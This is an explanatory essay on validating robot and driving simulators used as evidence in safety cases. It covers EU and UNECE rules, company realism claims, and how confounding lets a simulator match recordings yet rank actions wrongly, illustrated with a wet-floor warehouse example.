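# Validating the robot simulators used in safety cases: do they rank actions correctly?

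## What is a robot simulator used for in a safety case?

A robot simulator is a program that predicts what a robot would observe and cause if it took given actions. Engineers use simulators to train robots and self-driving vehicles, to find faults in their software, and to gather evidence that a machine is safe enough to work near people. A million simulated hours without an injury are only as trustworthy as the simulator that produced them. Validation is the work of showing that a simulator can be trusted for this purpose. A common check compares the simulator's output with recordings from real robots. A simulator can pass that check and still rank two actions in the wrong order, predicting that the more dangerous one is safer.

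### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, gives the official defence definition, which limits the argument to "a given application in a given environment". A case for a robot in a dry warehouse therefore does not carry over to the same robot in a cold store with ice on the floor.

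Safety engineers often divide the reasoning in a safety case into claim, argument and evidence, as in a worked example in *MASSC Issue 3*, the UK manual on safety cases for military aircraft. The claim is what the developer needs to establish, for example that a warehouse robot will injure a worker less than once in ten million hours. The evidence can include braking measurements, test logs and simulated runs. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, and it is the most difficult part because it has to include steps such as "the simulated floor is as slippery as the real one".

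Regulators expect simulation to be part of the evidence. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the nuclear and civil aviation regulators, discussed what they want to see for autonomous inspection robots. Among other things, they want simulation and pilot testing, physical tests alongside the digital ones, and an open statement of the safety case's assumptions about the robot and its surroundings. A simulator contains many such assumptions, most of them hidden in code or training data.

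Safety cases use simulators partly because the events that matter are too rare to study by testing the real machine alone. If a fleet runs for $n$ hours without a failure, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$ per hour. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) cites a threshold for aircraft of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. Showing by flying alone that an aircraft meets this threshold would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Nearly all the data that a safe system produces are about situations in which nothing went wrong, a general problem that the paper calls the curse of rarity.

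Real trials are also slow. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, cite a figure of 100 human hours for 2,500 trials of OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot arm. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 trials would have had about a one-in-five chance of appearing in those trials. Some real trials should not be run at all, such as sending a robot towards a person to find out whether it stops. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, describe safety testing in the real world as "unsafe by definition, time-consuming, and costly", and conclude that the safety case for a general-purpose robot must rely on offline evaluation, which includes simulation.

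Simulated runs can establish less than their number suggests. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, sorts safety evidence into formal (a proof), statistical (a bound on a probability) and empirical (observed behaviour without a guarantee). Simulated runs on their own are empirical evidence, and a plan that executes properly in a simulator may still fail on the physical robot.

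### A warehouse robot, and some vocabulary

A wheeled robot might carry crates through a warehouse at 2 metres a second. Several times a second it receives a camera image, a laser scan and a reading of its wheel speeds, which together make up its *observation*. It then sends its motors a command that sets its speed and steering, which is its *action*. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a trained neural network. Ma and colleagues write it as $a_t = \pi(o_t, s_t, l)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $s_t$ is the robot's own mechanical state, $l$ is an instruction and $a_t$ is the resulting action.

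A worker now steps into the aisle 2 metres ahead. The robot can brake in a straight line or turn sharply into an empty side aisle, which may scrape the crates against a rack. On a dry floor, braking slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops within 1 metre and braking is the better choice. But a leaking drum has left a film of clear water on the floor between the robot and the worker, though not in the side aisle. On the wet floor, the robot slows only a quarter as quickly. It would need 4 metres to stop, and would reach the worker still moving at 1.4 metres a second, so turning is now safer. The water does not show up in the camera image and the wheels have not yet slipped, so the observation is missing the fact that determines which action is safer. Such a fact is called a *hidden state*.

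To test braking in a simulator, an engineer starts the simulation at the moment the worker appears. The simulator predicts the next observation, the policy outputs an action in response, and the simulator predicts what follows from that action. This cycle repeats until the run ends. One such run is a *rollout*, and its length in steps or seconds is its *horizon*. Each prediction becomes the input to the next, so an error at the third step is still present at the thirtieth and has often grown.

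The test is a *closed loop* because the policy and the simulator react to each other. In an open-loop test, the engineer plays recorded images to the policy and notes what it would have done. If the robot in the recording turned, the images keep showing the side aisle whatever the policy commands, so the test cannot show what would have happened if the robot had braked.

### Three kinds of simulator

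In a physics-based simulator, programmers specify the shapes, masses and friction of objects, and an engine computes how they move in steps of a few thousandths of a second. The user has to trust the equations, the values entered, and the numerical shortcuts that make the program fast enough to use. Contact between objects is a well-known source of error. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, examined simulated trials in which a robot arm places a can in a basket. In one trial, the policy had put the can down correctly when the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second within a single physics step, with no part of the robot touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure of the policy.

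Zhou and colleagues traced such ejections to a fixed threshold in the collision code of PhysX, a widely used engine. The code calculated an overlap of about 2 centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall when they were not touching, and the engine then removed the whole overlap at once. On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained an event of this kind. When the researchers set the can at 300 resting positions in the basket, it flew out in 91 percent of them in PhysX with the benchmark's settings, and in 5 percent in MuJoCo, another popular engine. This error made the policy look worse than it was, but a different error could make a policy look better than it is.

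A reconstructed simulator starts from a recording instead. *Instant NuRec* (2026), for example, presents a network that turns a short multi-camera driving log into a three-dimensional scene made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, a technique called Gaussian splatting. An engineer can then send a simulated car through the scene on a different path. The images are very good close to the original path because they come from the real street. As the car moves away from that path, the user has to trust how the simulator fills in what the cameras didn't record, such as the far side of a car filmed only from behind.

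The way a simulator draws a single car can strongly affect how often a driving policy collides in simulation. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) altered nine recorded street scenes so that one other car cut in, approached head-on or stood still, and ran the same driving policy through 54 such encounters. When the other car was drawn by an existing reconstruction method, 12 of the 54 runs ended without a collision. When it was drawn by a method that fills in its unseen sides, with the same motion, 34 did. Zhao and colleagues count this as an improvement, and they may well be right, because the older drawings have visible defects. But nobody drove these altered scenes for real, so the experiment doesn't show which result is correct.

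The third kind is the learned world model, a network that learns from recordings, without hand-written physics, how scenes change when a robot acts. Its output is often video. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind made by training its video generator, Veo 2, further on robot data. Given the first images from a robot's four cameras and a series of commanded poses, the model generates what the cameras would see next. Learned world models are attractive because they can cover a wide range of objects and scenes. A physics engine needs a separate model of every laptop and pair of scissors, copes badly with soft objects and people, and can take months of work before its images are realistic enough for the policy.

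In exchange, the user has to trust that the training data contained enough examples of the relevant cause and effect. Sinha and colleagues point out that such models are poor at predicting situations missing from that data. In one of the Google DeepMind videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles another. The rollouts in that work last 8 seconds, which would be long enough for the encounter in the wet aisle but would cover very little of a warehouse shift.

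These kinds overlap. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, use a trained network to fill in the missing sides of a car in a reconstructed street.

### Four demands on a simulator

People who call a simulator "accurate" may mean any of four things, and a simulator can have some of them without the others.

*Resemblance* means that the simulator's output looks like the recordings. One can judge this by eye, by image statistics, or by comparing how a policy behaves on each. *DecoupleGS* (2026) uses the third method. A driving policy's average path error was 0.76 metres on real camera images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres on images of the same drives from four simulators. This test is more useful than judging the images by eye, but it is still open-loop. *WALL-SS* (2026), which presents a world model for robot arms, argues that replaying recordings accurately does not establish whether a model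 can evaluate policies, because errors in a rollout may change the actions that follow.

*Responsiveness* means that the predicted outcome changes in the right direction and by the right amount when the action changes. *WorldSimProbe* (2026) tested this by changing a robot's actions by larger and larger amounts. The reference physics simulator responded in proportion, but the learned world models responded too weakly, to varying degrees. If a warehouse simulator had this fault, a simulated robot that braked twice as hard would stop only slightly sooner. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why this matters to safety engineers. A model may learn that poor visibility goes together with collisions, but the engineer needs to know how safety changes when visibility gets worse.

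*Ordering* means that the simulator ranks the options correctly from safest to most dangerous. The options may be single actions in one situation (brake or turn) or whole policies over many runs (last month's software or this month's). The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) treats this as the purpose of using a world model for evaluation, and argues that the model's rollouts must be reliable enough to rank, select and reject policies, which realism alone does not guarantee.

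*Calibration* means that the simulator's predicted rates match the real ones. If it predicts one collision in 10,000 encounters, real encounters should produce about one in 10,000. A simulator can rank policies well without being calibrated. The Google DeepMind simulator ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately against real trials, but its predicted success rates were consistently lower than the real ones.

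Errors in the other direction are more worrying for safety. *WALL-SS* reports 600 matched pairs of simulated and real runs, and in 45 of the 332 pairs where the real robot failed, the simulated one succeeded. The average success rate was nevertheless only 2.8 percentage points too high. Forty-five runs in 600 come to 7.5 points, so mistakes of the opposite sort presumably cancelled a good part of the excess. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes the same optimism in other world models, which generated video of completed grasps where the grasp had failed. Going by the line fitted to their results, a policy that really succeeds 10 percent of the time would score about 18 percent. (The "real" results there came from a physics simulator.)

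A simulator that doubles every injury rate is badly calibrated but still orders every pair of policies correctly. Smaller errors can reverse the order. If two policies have true rates of 1.0 and 1.1 injuries per million hours and the simulator estimates 1.1 and 1.0, both estimates are within about 10 percent of the true rates, but the order is wrong. Good calibration guarantees the correct order only if the error in each rate is less than half the gap between the true rates.

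### Which claims need which demand

For some claims in a safety case, it is enough that the simulator looks like the real world. For example, realistic images of people in safety vests are fair evidence for the claim "The camera system detects a person in a safety vest at 20 metres", because that claim is about images.

A simulator does not have to be perfect to find hazards, because a person can check each finding afterwards. Choromanski and colleagues edited people and dangerous objects into the simulator's starting images and looked for bad behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a human hand. They then rebuilt scenes like this with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour from the real robot. A simulated run without an accident cannot be checked in this way.

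Choosing between two software versions requires ranking them by safety. A safety monitor also needs a ranking to pick the least dangerous of several actions while the robot is moving. A ranking can also support a claim about an absolute rate. Suppose the old version has a known injury rate from a long service record, and the simulator ranks the new version as safer. If that ranking is right for the same warehouses and the same work, the new version's real injury rate is below the recorded one. The developer can then use the recorded rate as an upper limit without relying on any simulated number.

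A new machine has no such record, so a claim about its injury rate requires calibration. He and colleagues write this kind of claim as $E_{P(s)}[f(s)] < \theta$, where $s$ is a scenario, $P(s)$ describes how often each scenario arises, $f(s)$ is 1 if the scenario ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the rate that the developer promises to stay below. The simulator has to get both $f$ and $P$ right. If the floor is wet in one simulated shift out of a thousand but in one real shift out of a hundred, the estimated injury rate will be wrong even if every rollout is perfect. The same error can reverse a comparison between two versions if one is better on wet floors and the other on dry floors.

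## How do regulators, standards and companies validate simulators now?

Engineers usually take a simulator through three steps before relying on it in a safety case. Verification checks that the program computes what its designers intended. Validation checks that its results agree with reality closely enough for a stated use. Accreditation is the decision to accept the simulator for that use, which a regulator, a customer or the developer's own safety manager may make. The European Union has detailed rules on these steps for driverless vehicles, but they contain no test of whether a simulator ranks two actions correctly.

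### Verification, validation and accreditation

The warehouse robot's brakes show how the steps differ. A robot that moves at speed $v$ and slows by $a$ metres per second every second needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 2 metres a second on a dry floor, where $a = 2$, that is 1 metre. A simulator that moves the robot forward in time steps of a tenth of a second, using its speed at the start of each step, will predict 1.1 metres. With time steps of a hundredth of a second, it will predict 1.01 metres. The error shrinks in proportion to the time step, which is good evidence that the code solves the intended equation. Engineers call this check a convergence analysis. It is part of verification and doesn't require a real robot.

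Validation requires a real robot. The engineers brake it from 2 metres a second several times and compare the stopping distances with the simulated ones. If the real robot stops within 0.97 to 1.05 metres, they may reasonably trust the simulator for emergency stops on a dry floor. These tests don't show whether the simulator is accurate on a wet floor, where the same robot needs 4 metres to stop. A simulator can have correct code and match the dry-floor tests without modelling water at all.

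In accreditation, someone reads this evidence and decides what the simulator may be used for. A safety manager might accept the simulator for dry aisles but not for the cold store.

### What EU law requires

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how authorities in the EU approve fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its Annex III covers the "virtual toolchain", the simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to help show that its driving system is safe. The manufacturer must provide a "simulation handbook" with evidence of what the simulator can do, how well it reproduces real data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the roads in question. These topics closely follow earlier guidelines from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the main international forum for vehicle rules. The assessment ends by defining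 the conditions under which the simulator can support approval, called its envelope.

For verification, the manufacturer must show that no numerical or logical flaws affect the models. It must also search the range of inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. Such a search should find faults like the can that flew out of its basket in PhysX, because that fault appeared in most of the resting positions the researchers tried. The manufacturer must also estimate numerical errors, such as the extra 10 centimetres in the braking example, and keep them small enough not to affect the validation.

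Verification under Part 4 also includes a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers change the simulator's inputs slightly and record how much the output changes. This measures how strongly the simulated result reacts, but the manufacturer does not have to show that the real vehicle reacts as strongly. If the simulator responded too weakly to braking, the analysis would record the weak response but might not show that it was wrong. Engineers would find the fault only if the validation tests included both hard and gentle braking.

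The manufacturer chooses the scenarios, measures and pass mark for validation. The scenarios should cover as much as possible of the *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and speeds for which the vehicle is designed. The measures may include detection rates, positions and speeds over time, or when the vehicle starts to brake. Part 4 sets no numerical pass mark, but the manufacturer must justify its choice. It must also estimate the uncertainty in the models' inputs, parameters and structure, carry it through to the results, and add safety margins to match.

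The type-approval authority then assesses the documents. It "may" carry out physical tests of the complete tool, so an independent check against a real vehicle is optional. The authority is not allowed to substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's on whether the simulation team is competent.

Under these rules, a manufacturer can compare simulated and real outputs, such as camera detections, or run the same scenario in simulation and on a test track and compare behaviour, such as the braking point. Part 4 does not require manufacturers to check whether simulation and physical tests rank alternatives in the same order. Small errors can reverse that order even when every result is within the tolerance.

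*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly to prepare for unlimited numbers of vehicles with automated valet parking. Until then, the EU had allowed driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The amendment did not change Part 4, so its requirements for simulators may soon apply to much larger fleets.

### Combining separately validated parts

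Part 4 lets the manufacturer validate the sensor models, the vehicle model and the traffic environment separately, or the integrated system, or any combination of these. Validating the parts separately is much easier, because a brake model, for example, needs only a brake test, but it doesn't show how the errors in the parts combine.

Three teams could each validate their own model to within 10 percent, and the combined simulator could still predict a safe stop where the real robot would hit someone. For example, a simulated robot might detect a worker 1.4 metres away, travel 0.2 metres before its brakes respond, and need another metre to stop. It would stop 20 centimetres short of the worker. If each of those three figures is 10 percent too favourable, the real robot detects the worker at 1.26 metres but needs 1.32 metres to stop, so it hits him. Any one of these errors alone would have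 left a gap.

*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) compared five frameworks for judging simulations, including the EU rules, a NASA standard and a scheme that grades a model's maturity. It found that all five deal with stand-alone models and none offers a systematic way to judge a simulator assembled from several models. The frameworks also rely largely on what developers report about their own models, which is a serious weakness when a model comes from an outside supplier.

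Parts can also interact in ways that testing each part separately doesn't cover. When a robot brakes hard, its front end may dip enough that the worker leaves the camera's view. A camera test at constant speed would miss this, and so would a brake test without a camera.

Barbedienne and colleagues suggest asking how much each part affects the result that matters, and they review the available methods. Local sensitivity analysis takes the least computation. It changes each parameter slightly around its normal value and needs only one more run than there are parameters, but it assumes that the result changes roughly in a straight line near that value. In the braking example, each loss of 1 metre per second per second in braking on the dry floor adds about half a metre to the stopping distance. On the wet floor, braking falls from 2 to 0.5 metres per second per second, so the straight line predicts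 a stop in 1.75 metres. Braking therefore looks safe with the worker 2 metres away, but the true stopping distance is 4 metres.

Global methods explore the whole range of each parameter. In the Morris method, engineers start from many random settings and change one parameter at a time. With 20 parameters and 50 starting points, this takes 1,050 runs. It would reveal the curve the local method missed if the range of floor friction included wet floors. It would not reveal a hazard the model leaves out. Barbedienne and colleagues add that both local and global methods measure the influence of single parameters, but an engineer who combines models needs to know the influence of a whole sub-model.

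The obvious remedy is to test the assembled simulator against a complete real machine. The data for this are often unavailable because the machine is still being designed or a supplier won't share its measurements.

### The new UN rules

UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum held two votes on identical sets of rules because the countries belong to two overlapping treaties. A vehicle approved under the 1958 treaty can be sold in the other member countries without further checks, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The 1998 treaty, through which the United States, Canada and China took part, has no such mutual recognition.

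As of October 2026, the version of the rules under the 1958 treaty is not yet law, although press reports described the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted, and enter into force on the day of adoption, unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

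The new rules rely more on audits of the manufacturer's safety management, on the safety case and on monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained this to the forum in March, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers are to combine simulation, track tests and road tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the draft puts significant weight on the credibility of testing. The simulation provisions derive from the UNECE guidelines. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024) lists a July 2024 proposal to make the guidelines' advice on virtual testing binding.

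One of the more concrete requirements is coverage, the share of the intended driving conditions that the tests reach. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors check that simulated, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case. Foretellix sells testing software, so it has a commercial interest in this requirement, but the quoted wording supports its claim. Coverage is worth requiring, but simulated tests could include every combination of road, weather and traffic and still repeat the same error about wet roads in every rainy test.

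Much will depend on how authorities interpret the text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* summarises guidance that is still in draft and covers credibility frameworks for simulation. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has not committed to using the rules domestically. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, including how it could relate to any future domestic action.

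### Rules for other robots

Outside road vehicles, the rules cover simulators in much less detail. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, so a developer who relies on a simulator has to argue that it is good enough, but the standard sets no numerical threshold. ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, relies heavily on physical quantities such as a robot's stopping time and how hard it may press on a person. The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires makers of autonomous machinery to describe their testing and validation where safety depends on sensor data. Neither ISO 10218 nor the Machinery Regulation has a counterpart to Part 4 that sets out how to validate a simulator.

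The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which applies functional safety methods to AI, may eventually fill some of this gap. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that Riccardo Mariani, a vice-president at the chip maker NVIDIA, expects the series to become central to robot safety. He said it covers risk analysis, failure modes, verification and monitoring, with stricter requirements for more complex AI models, but he mentioned no criteria for simulators.

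Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* is a voluntary proposal that directly addresses learned simulators. It says that anyone deploying a system trained, tested or guided by a world model should first establish that the model is valid for that use. It calls for measuring physical validity and how well results transfer to real conditions, but it prescribes no particular test, arguing that the science is too young for rigid rules.

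Without specific rules, developers decide for themselves how far to rely on a simulation. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, used simulated ships to work out how accurate a ship's sensors need to be. Three of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships. The team ran each encounter 1,000 times at each of several levels of error in the other ship's measured position. When two ships crossed paths, errors of 8 metres or more cut the average closest distance between them from 358 metres to about 330.

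Noisier sensors plausibly bring ships closer together, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Løvoll and colleagues call their simulator low-fidelity because it has no wind, waves or currents, and they did not base its sensor errors on measurements from real equipment. They present the work as a demonstration of a method, which seems the right way to read it. Setting an actual sensor requirement would first require measuring the errors of real sensors.

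### What companies report

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published one of the most specific claims about a simulator. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) reported that the company's simulator, Waabi World, had reached a realism score of 99.7 percent. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, first makes a good argument against comparing overall statistics. A simulated truck and a real one may brake hard equally often, but the simulated truck may be braking for pedestrians who aren't there while the real one brakes for scraps of tyre on a motorway. The totals would match even though the simulator hadn't reproduced the real truck's fault.

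Waabi therefore compares individual drives. It records a real drive and builds a digital copy of the scene, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light. The same release of the driving software then drives through the copy in closed loop, usually for some tens of seconds. This produces two paths for the truck, a real one and a simulated one, and the score is

$$\text{realism} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100.$$

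This paired run is a much stronger test than comparing images or averages. But the 99.7 percent is hard to interpret because Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a truck on a 500-metre run could be 1.5 metres from its real path on average. An error of that size matters little along the road, but sideways it would put the truck partly in the next lane.

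The average can also hide rare failures. A hundred drives would score 99.7 percent if 99 matched perfectly and one was off by 30 percent, and that one might be the drive with the collision. Urtasun gives scores between 99.0 and 99.8 percent for five example drives, all routine lane changes, exits and merges. She does not give the number of drives behind the headline figure or name anyone outside Waabi who checked it. She calls the result "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator reproduces real driving, a claim that goes well beyond what she has published.

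The score also does not test whether the simulator ranks alternative manoeuvres correctly. For each scene, Waabi has a real record only of the manoeuvre the truck chose, not of those it rejected. For example, the simulator may be right about a lane change the truck made but badly wrong about what would have happened if the truck had braked.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published a method that compares alternatives. Its collision-avoidance tests put the company's driving system and a model of an attentive human driver through the same traffic conflicts, then rank the two by how often each avoids a crash. Because the tests run largely in simulation, the ranking still needs to be checked against real outcomes.

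NVIDIA's Halos safety platform combines hardware, software and simulation with support for certification. In the talk that ZDNet Korea reported, Mariani said that simulation speeds up learning but that developers prove their assumptions through deployment in the field. He did not compare simulated and real runs, so his account of Halos is not evidence about outputs, paired behaviour or ranking.

### Beyond the tested scenarios

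Academic research has not settled these questions either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 94 percent report some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61, about a quarter, report measures from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only sensor data may show that simulated camera images have improved, but it can't show whether simulated crashes have become more accurate.

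Even the studies with several kinds of measure do not establish which differences change a test's verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish false confidence, where failures of the real vehicle do not appear in simulation, from false alarms like the ejected can, which lead engineers to look for defects the machine does not have. Earlier studies they cite found that failures in simulation carry over only partly to physical vehicles and that different simulators give different results for the same driver-assistance system. The survey recommends judging each simulator against the specific claim it is meant to support.

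Extrapolation makes this harder, because a simulator is most useful in situations that nobody has tested in the real world. Part 4 requires validation scenarios sufficient for the toolchain to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope", but gives no method for showing this. Barbedienne and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. Because a model may be valid under some conditions and invalid under others, they want engineers to use each sub-model only within the range for which it was validated.

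The stricter view is safer, but it would rule out using simulators for many of the rare events they are built to test. A workable position probably lies between the two views and depends on how the new conditions differ from the tested ones. If the warehouse robot's simulated stops match the real ones at 1, 1.5 and 2 metres a second, developers can reasonably trust the simulator at 1.8, because the same physics applies and stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. But dry-floor tests, however many, don't justify the same trust on a wet floor. Someone first has to know that water matters, add it to the simulator, and measure how the real robot brakes on it.

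## Why can a simulator match recorded observations and still rank actions wrongly?

Recordings show what happened after actions that someone chose, often for reasons the robot's sensors did not record. A simulator that reproduces the recordings may attribute a result to an action when the result came from the reason for choosing it, and so rank the actions wrongly.

### A wet floor that only the operators see

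Suppose that people collect data for a warehouse robot by walking beside it with a hand-held controller and driving it along an aisle. The floor is wet on 20 percent of the trips. The robot's sensors miss the water, but the operators see it, and they slow down exactly when the floor is wet. In this invented example, the chance of a slip on each trip depends on the floor and the speed:

| | Fast | Slow |
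|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 1% | 0.5% |
| Wet floor | 20% | 4% |

A robot slips less often when it drives slowly, on both wet and dry floors. Its log covers 100,000 trips but doesn't record whether the floor was wet. The robot drove fast on 80,000 trips, all on dry floors, with about 800 slips. It drove slowly on the other 20,000, all on wet floors, also with about 800 slips. The logged slip rate is therefore 1 percent for fast driving and 4 percent for slow driving, and a simulator that reproduces these rates ranks fast driving as safer.

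This simulator would pass the usual checks. Its slip rate matches the log at each speed and overall, at 1.6 percent, and its images could be perfect. Engineers often test a simulator on recordings held back from training, but the same operators drove those trips, so this simulator would pass that test too. Recording a million more such trips would only make the estimates of the same misleading rates more precise.

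Now let the robot choose its own speed without knowing about the water. Whatever speed it picks, it will meet a wet floor on 20 percent of its trips, so the true slip rates are

$$\text{fast: } 0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 4.8\%$$

$$\text{slow: } 0.8 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 1.2\%.$$

Fast driving is four times as dangerous as slow driving, but the simulator predicts exactly the reverse. A developer who trusted the simulator would expect one slip in 100 fast trips, when nearly five would occur.

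Writing $w$ for the state of the floor and $a$ for the action, the logged rate and the true rate are

$$P(\text{slip} \mid a) = \sum_w P(\text{slip} \mid a, w)\, P(w \mid a)$$

$$P(\text{slip} \mid do(a)) = \sum_w P(\text{slip} \mid a, w)\, P(w).$$

The notation $do(a)$, from causal inference, means that someone imposes action $a$ whatever the circumstances. The two formulas differ only in how they weight the wet and dry floors. In the log, every slow trip was on a wet floor, so $P(\text{wet} \mid \text{slow}) = 1$. But imposing the slow speed does not change how often the floor is wet, which remains 20 percent of the time. A learned world model that receives a command to drive slowly will tend to generate wet-floor slips, because every slow trip in its training data was on a wet floor.

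Statisticians call a hidden factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome a *confounder*, and the resulting distortion *confounding*. The log can rank the actions wrongly even if operators don't always slow down on wet floors. If they never slow down on dry floors, the ranking is wrong whenever they slow down on more than a quarter of wet trips. If they always slow down on wet floors, adding slow trips on dry floors still leaves the ranking wrong, because the logged rate for slow driving never falls below 1.2 percent, while the rate for fast driving stays at 1 percent.

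*Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent can reach its goal by a short route near lava. The demonstrator can observe the wind and goes forward only when it is favourable, so no recorded forward move ends in the lava. An agent that learns from these records but cannot observe the wind goes forward in any wind. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that the problem can also arise when robots collect the training data in a controlled setting, with sensors that the deployed robot lacks.

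An unrecorded state causes confounding only if it also affects the choice of action. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) makes this point for robots that handle objects of unknown mass and friction. If the warehouse operators couldn't see the water, their speed would not depend on it, and the log would show the correct 4.8 and 1.2 percent.

### Three questions about the same action

The wet-floor example involves three kinds of prediction, which answer different questions:

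- **Observational:** When the operators drove fast, how often did the robot slip? (1 percent.)
- **Interventional:** If the robot always drives fast, how often will it slip? (4.8 percent.)
- **Counterfactual:** This robot drove fast this morning and slipped. Would it have slipped if it had driven slowly?

Ranking actions requires interventional predictions, which are predictions of what would happen if someone imposed a given action. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about world models used to make decisions. It avoids calling these predictions "counterfactual" because, in the technical sense, a counterfactual prediction must also hold fixed the chance events of one particular occasion. Many robot learning papers use the word more loosely, so a claim of "counterfactual accuracy" may only mean that the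 simulator makes accurate interventional predictions.

### What the recordings leave open

Data *identify* an action's effect if an unlimited amount of the same kind of data would determine it. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves that recordings of demonstrations do not, in general, identify the effects of actions. The proof constructs pairs of worlds that produce identical recordings but respond differently when someone imposes an action. Training a larger network on more of the same recordings would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. Identification fails for two separate reasons.

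One reason is *missing action coverage*. In Yu's first pair of worlds, the demonstrator always chooses action 0, and the outcome is always 0. Action 1 would also have led to outcome 0 in one world, but to outcome 1 in the other. For the warehouse robot, take action 0 to be braking, action 1 to be turning, and outcome 1 to be a collision. If the operators always brake when a worker steps out, nobody can tell from a log of a million safe stops whether turning would be harmless or would always end in a collision.

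An engineer can still simulate the turn, but the rollout will depend on the simulator's design and on what it learned from other situations. Thousands of turns in empty aisles, for example, may be little help in predicting a turn with a person 2 metres away.

Searching for the best action in the simulator can make this worse. Yu and colleagues describe how planning programs tend to select actions for which a model is too optimistic. Even if a simulator overestimates and underestimates the risk of untried manoeuvres equally often, the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted risk is likely to be one whose risk it has underestimated. A simulator can therefore be accurate on average and still underestimate the risk of the manoeuvre the robot chooses.

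The other cause is confounding, which Yu's second pair of worlds isolates. A demonstrator sees a fair coin land on 0 or 1 and takes the matching action. In one world, the action determines the outcome, while in the other, the coin does and the action has no effect. In both worlds, half the records show action 0 with outcome 0, and half show action 1 with outcome 1. If someone imposes action 1 regardless of the coin, the outcome is always 1 in the first world but only half the time in the second.

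Counting actions in the log would not reveal this problem, because both actions appear in half the records. An engineer who checked the wet-floor log would likewise find plenty of fast trips and plenty of slow ones. The dangerous combination, a fast trip on a wet floor, is missing, but nobody can see that it is missing from a log that doesn't record water. (Some tests can still prove a simulator wrong despite hidden causes, but passing them does not prove it right.)

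Yu also calculates how large a loss this ignorance can cause. Suppose the familiar action always scores one half, and an untried action scores 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Someone who has only the recordings must behave the same way in both worlds. If they take the untried action with probability $p$, their score falls short of the best possible by $(1-p)/2$ in the first world and by $p/2$ in the second. The larger of these is at least one quarter, whatever $p$ is. Copying the demonstrator means $p = 0$ and a worst-case loss of one half. A single trial of the new action would show which world is the real one and remove the loss.

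One trial is enough in this example only because the outcomes involve no chance. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between slip rates of 4.8 and 1.2 percent, an engineer would need about 350 trips at each speed. For injuries that happen once in millions of hours, no practical number of trials would be enough. Yu's theorem also shows only that recordings can fail to determine a ranking. Whether a particular log determines it depends on who chose the actions and what they knew.

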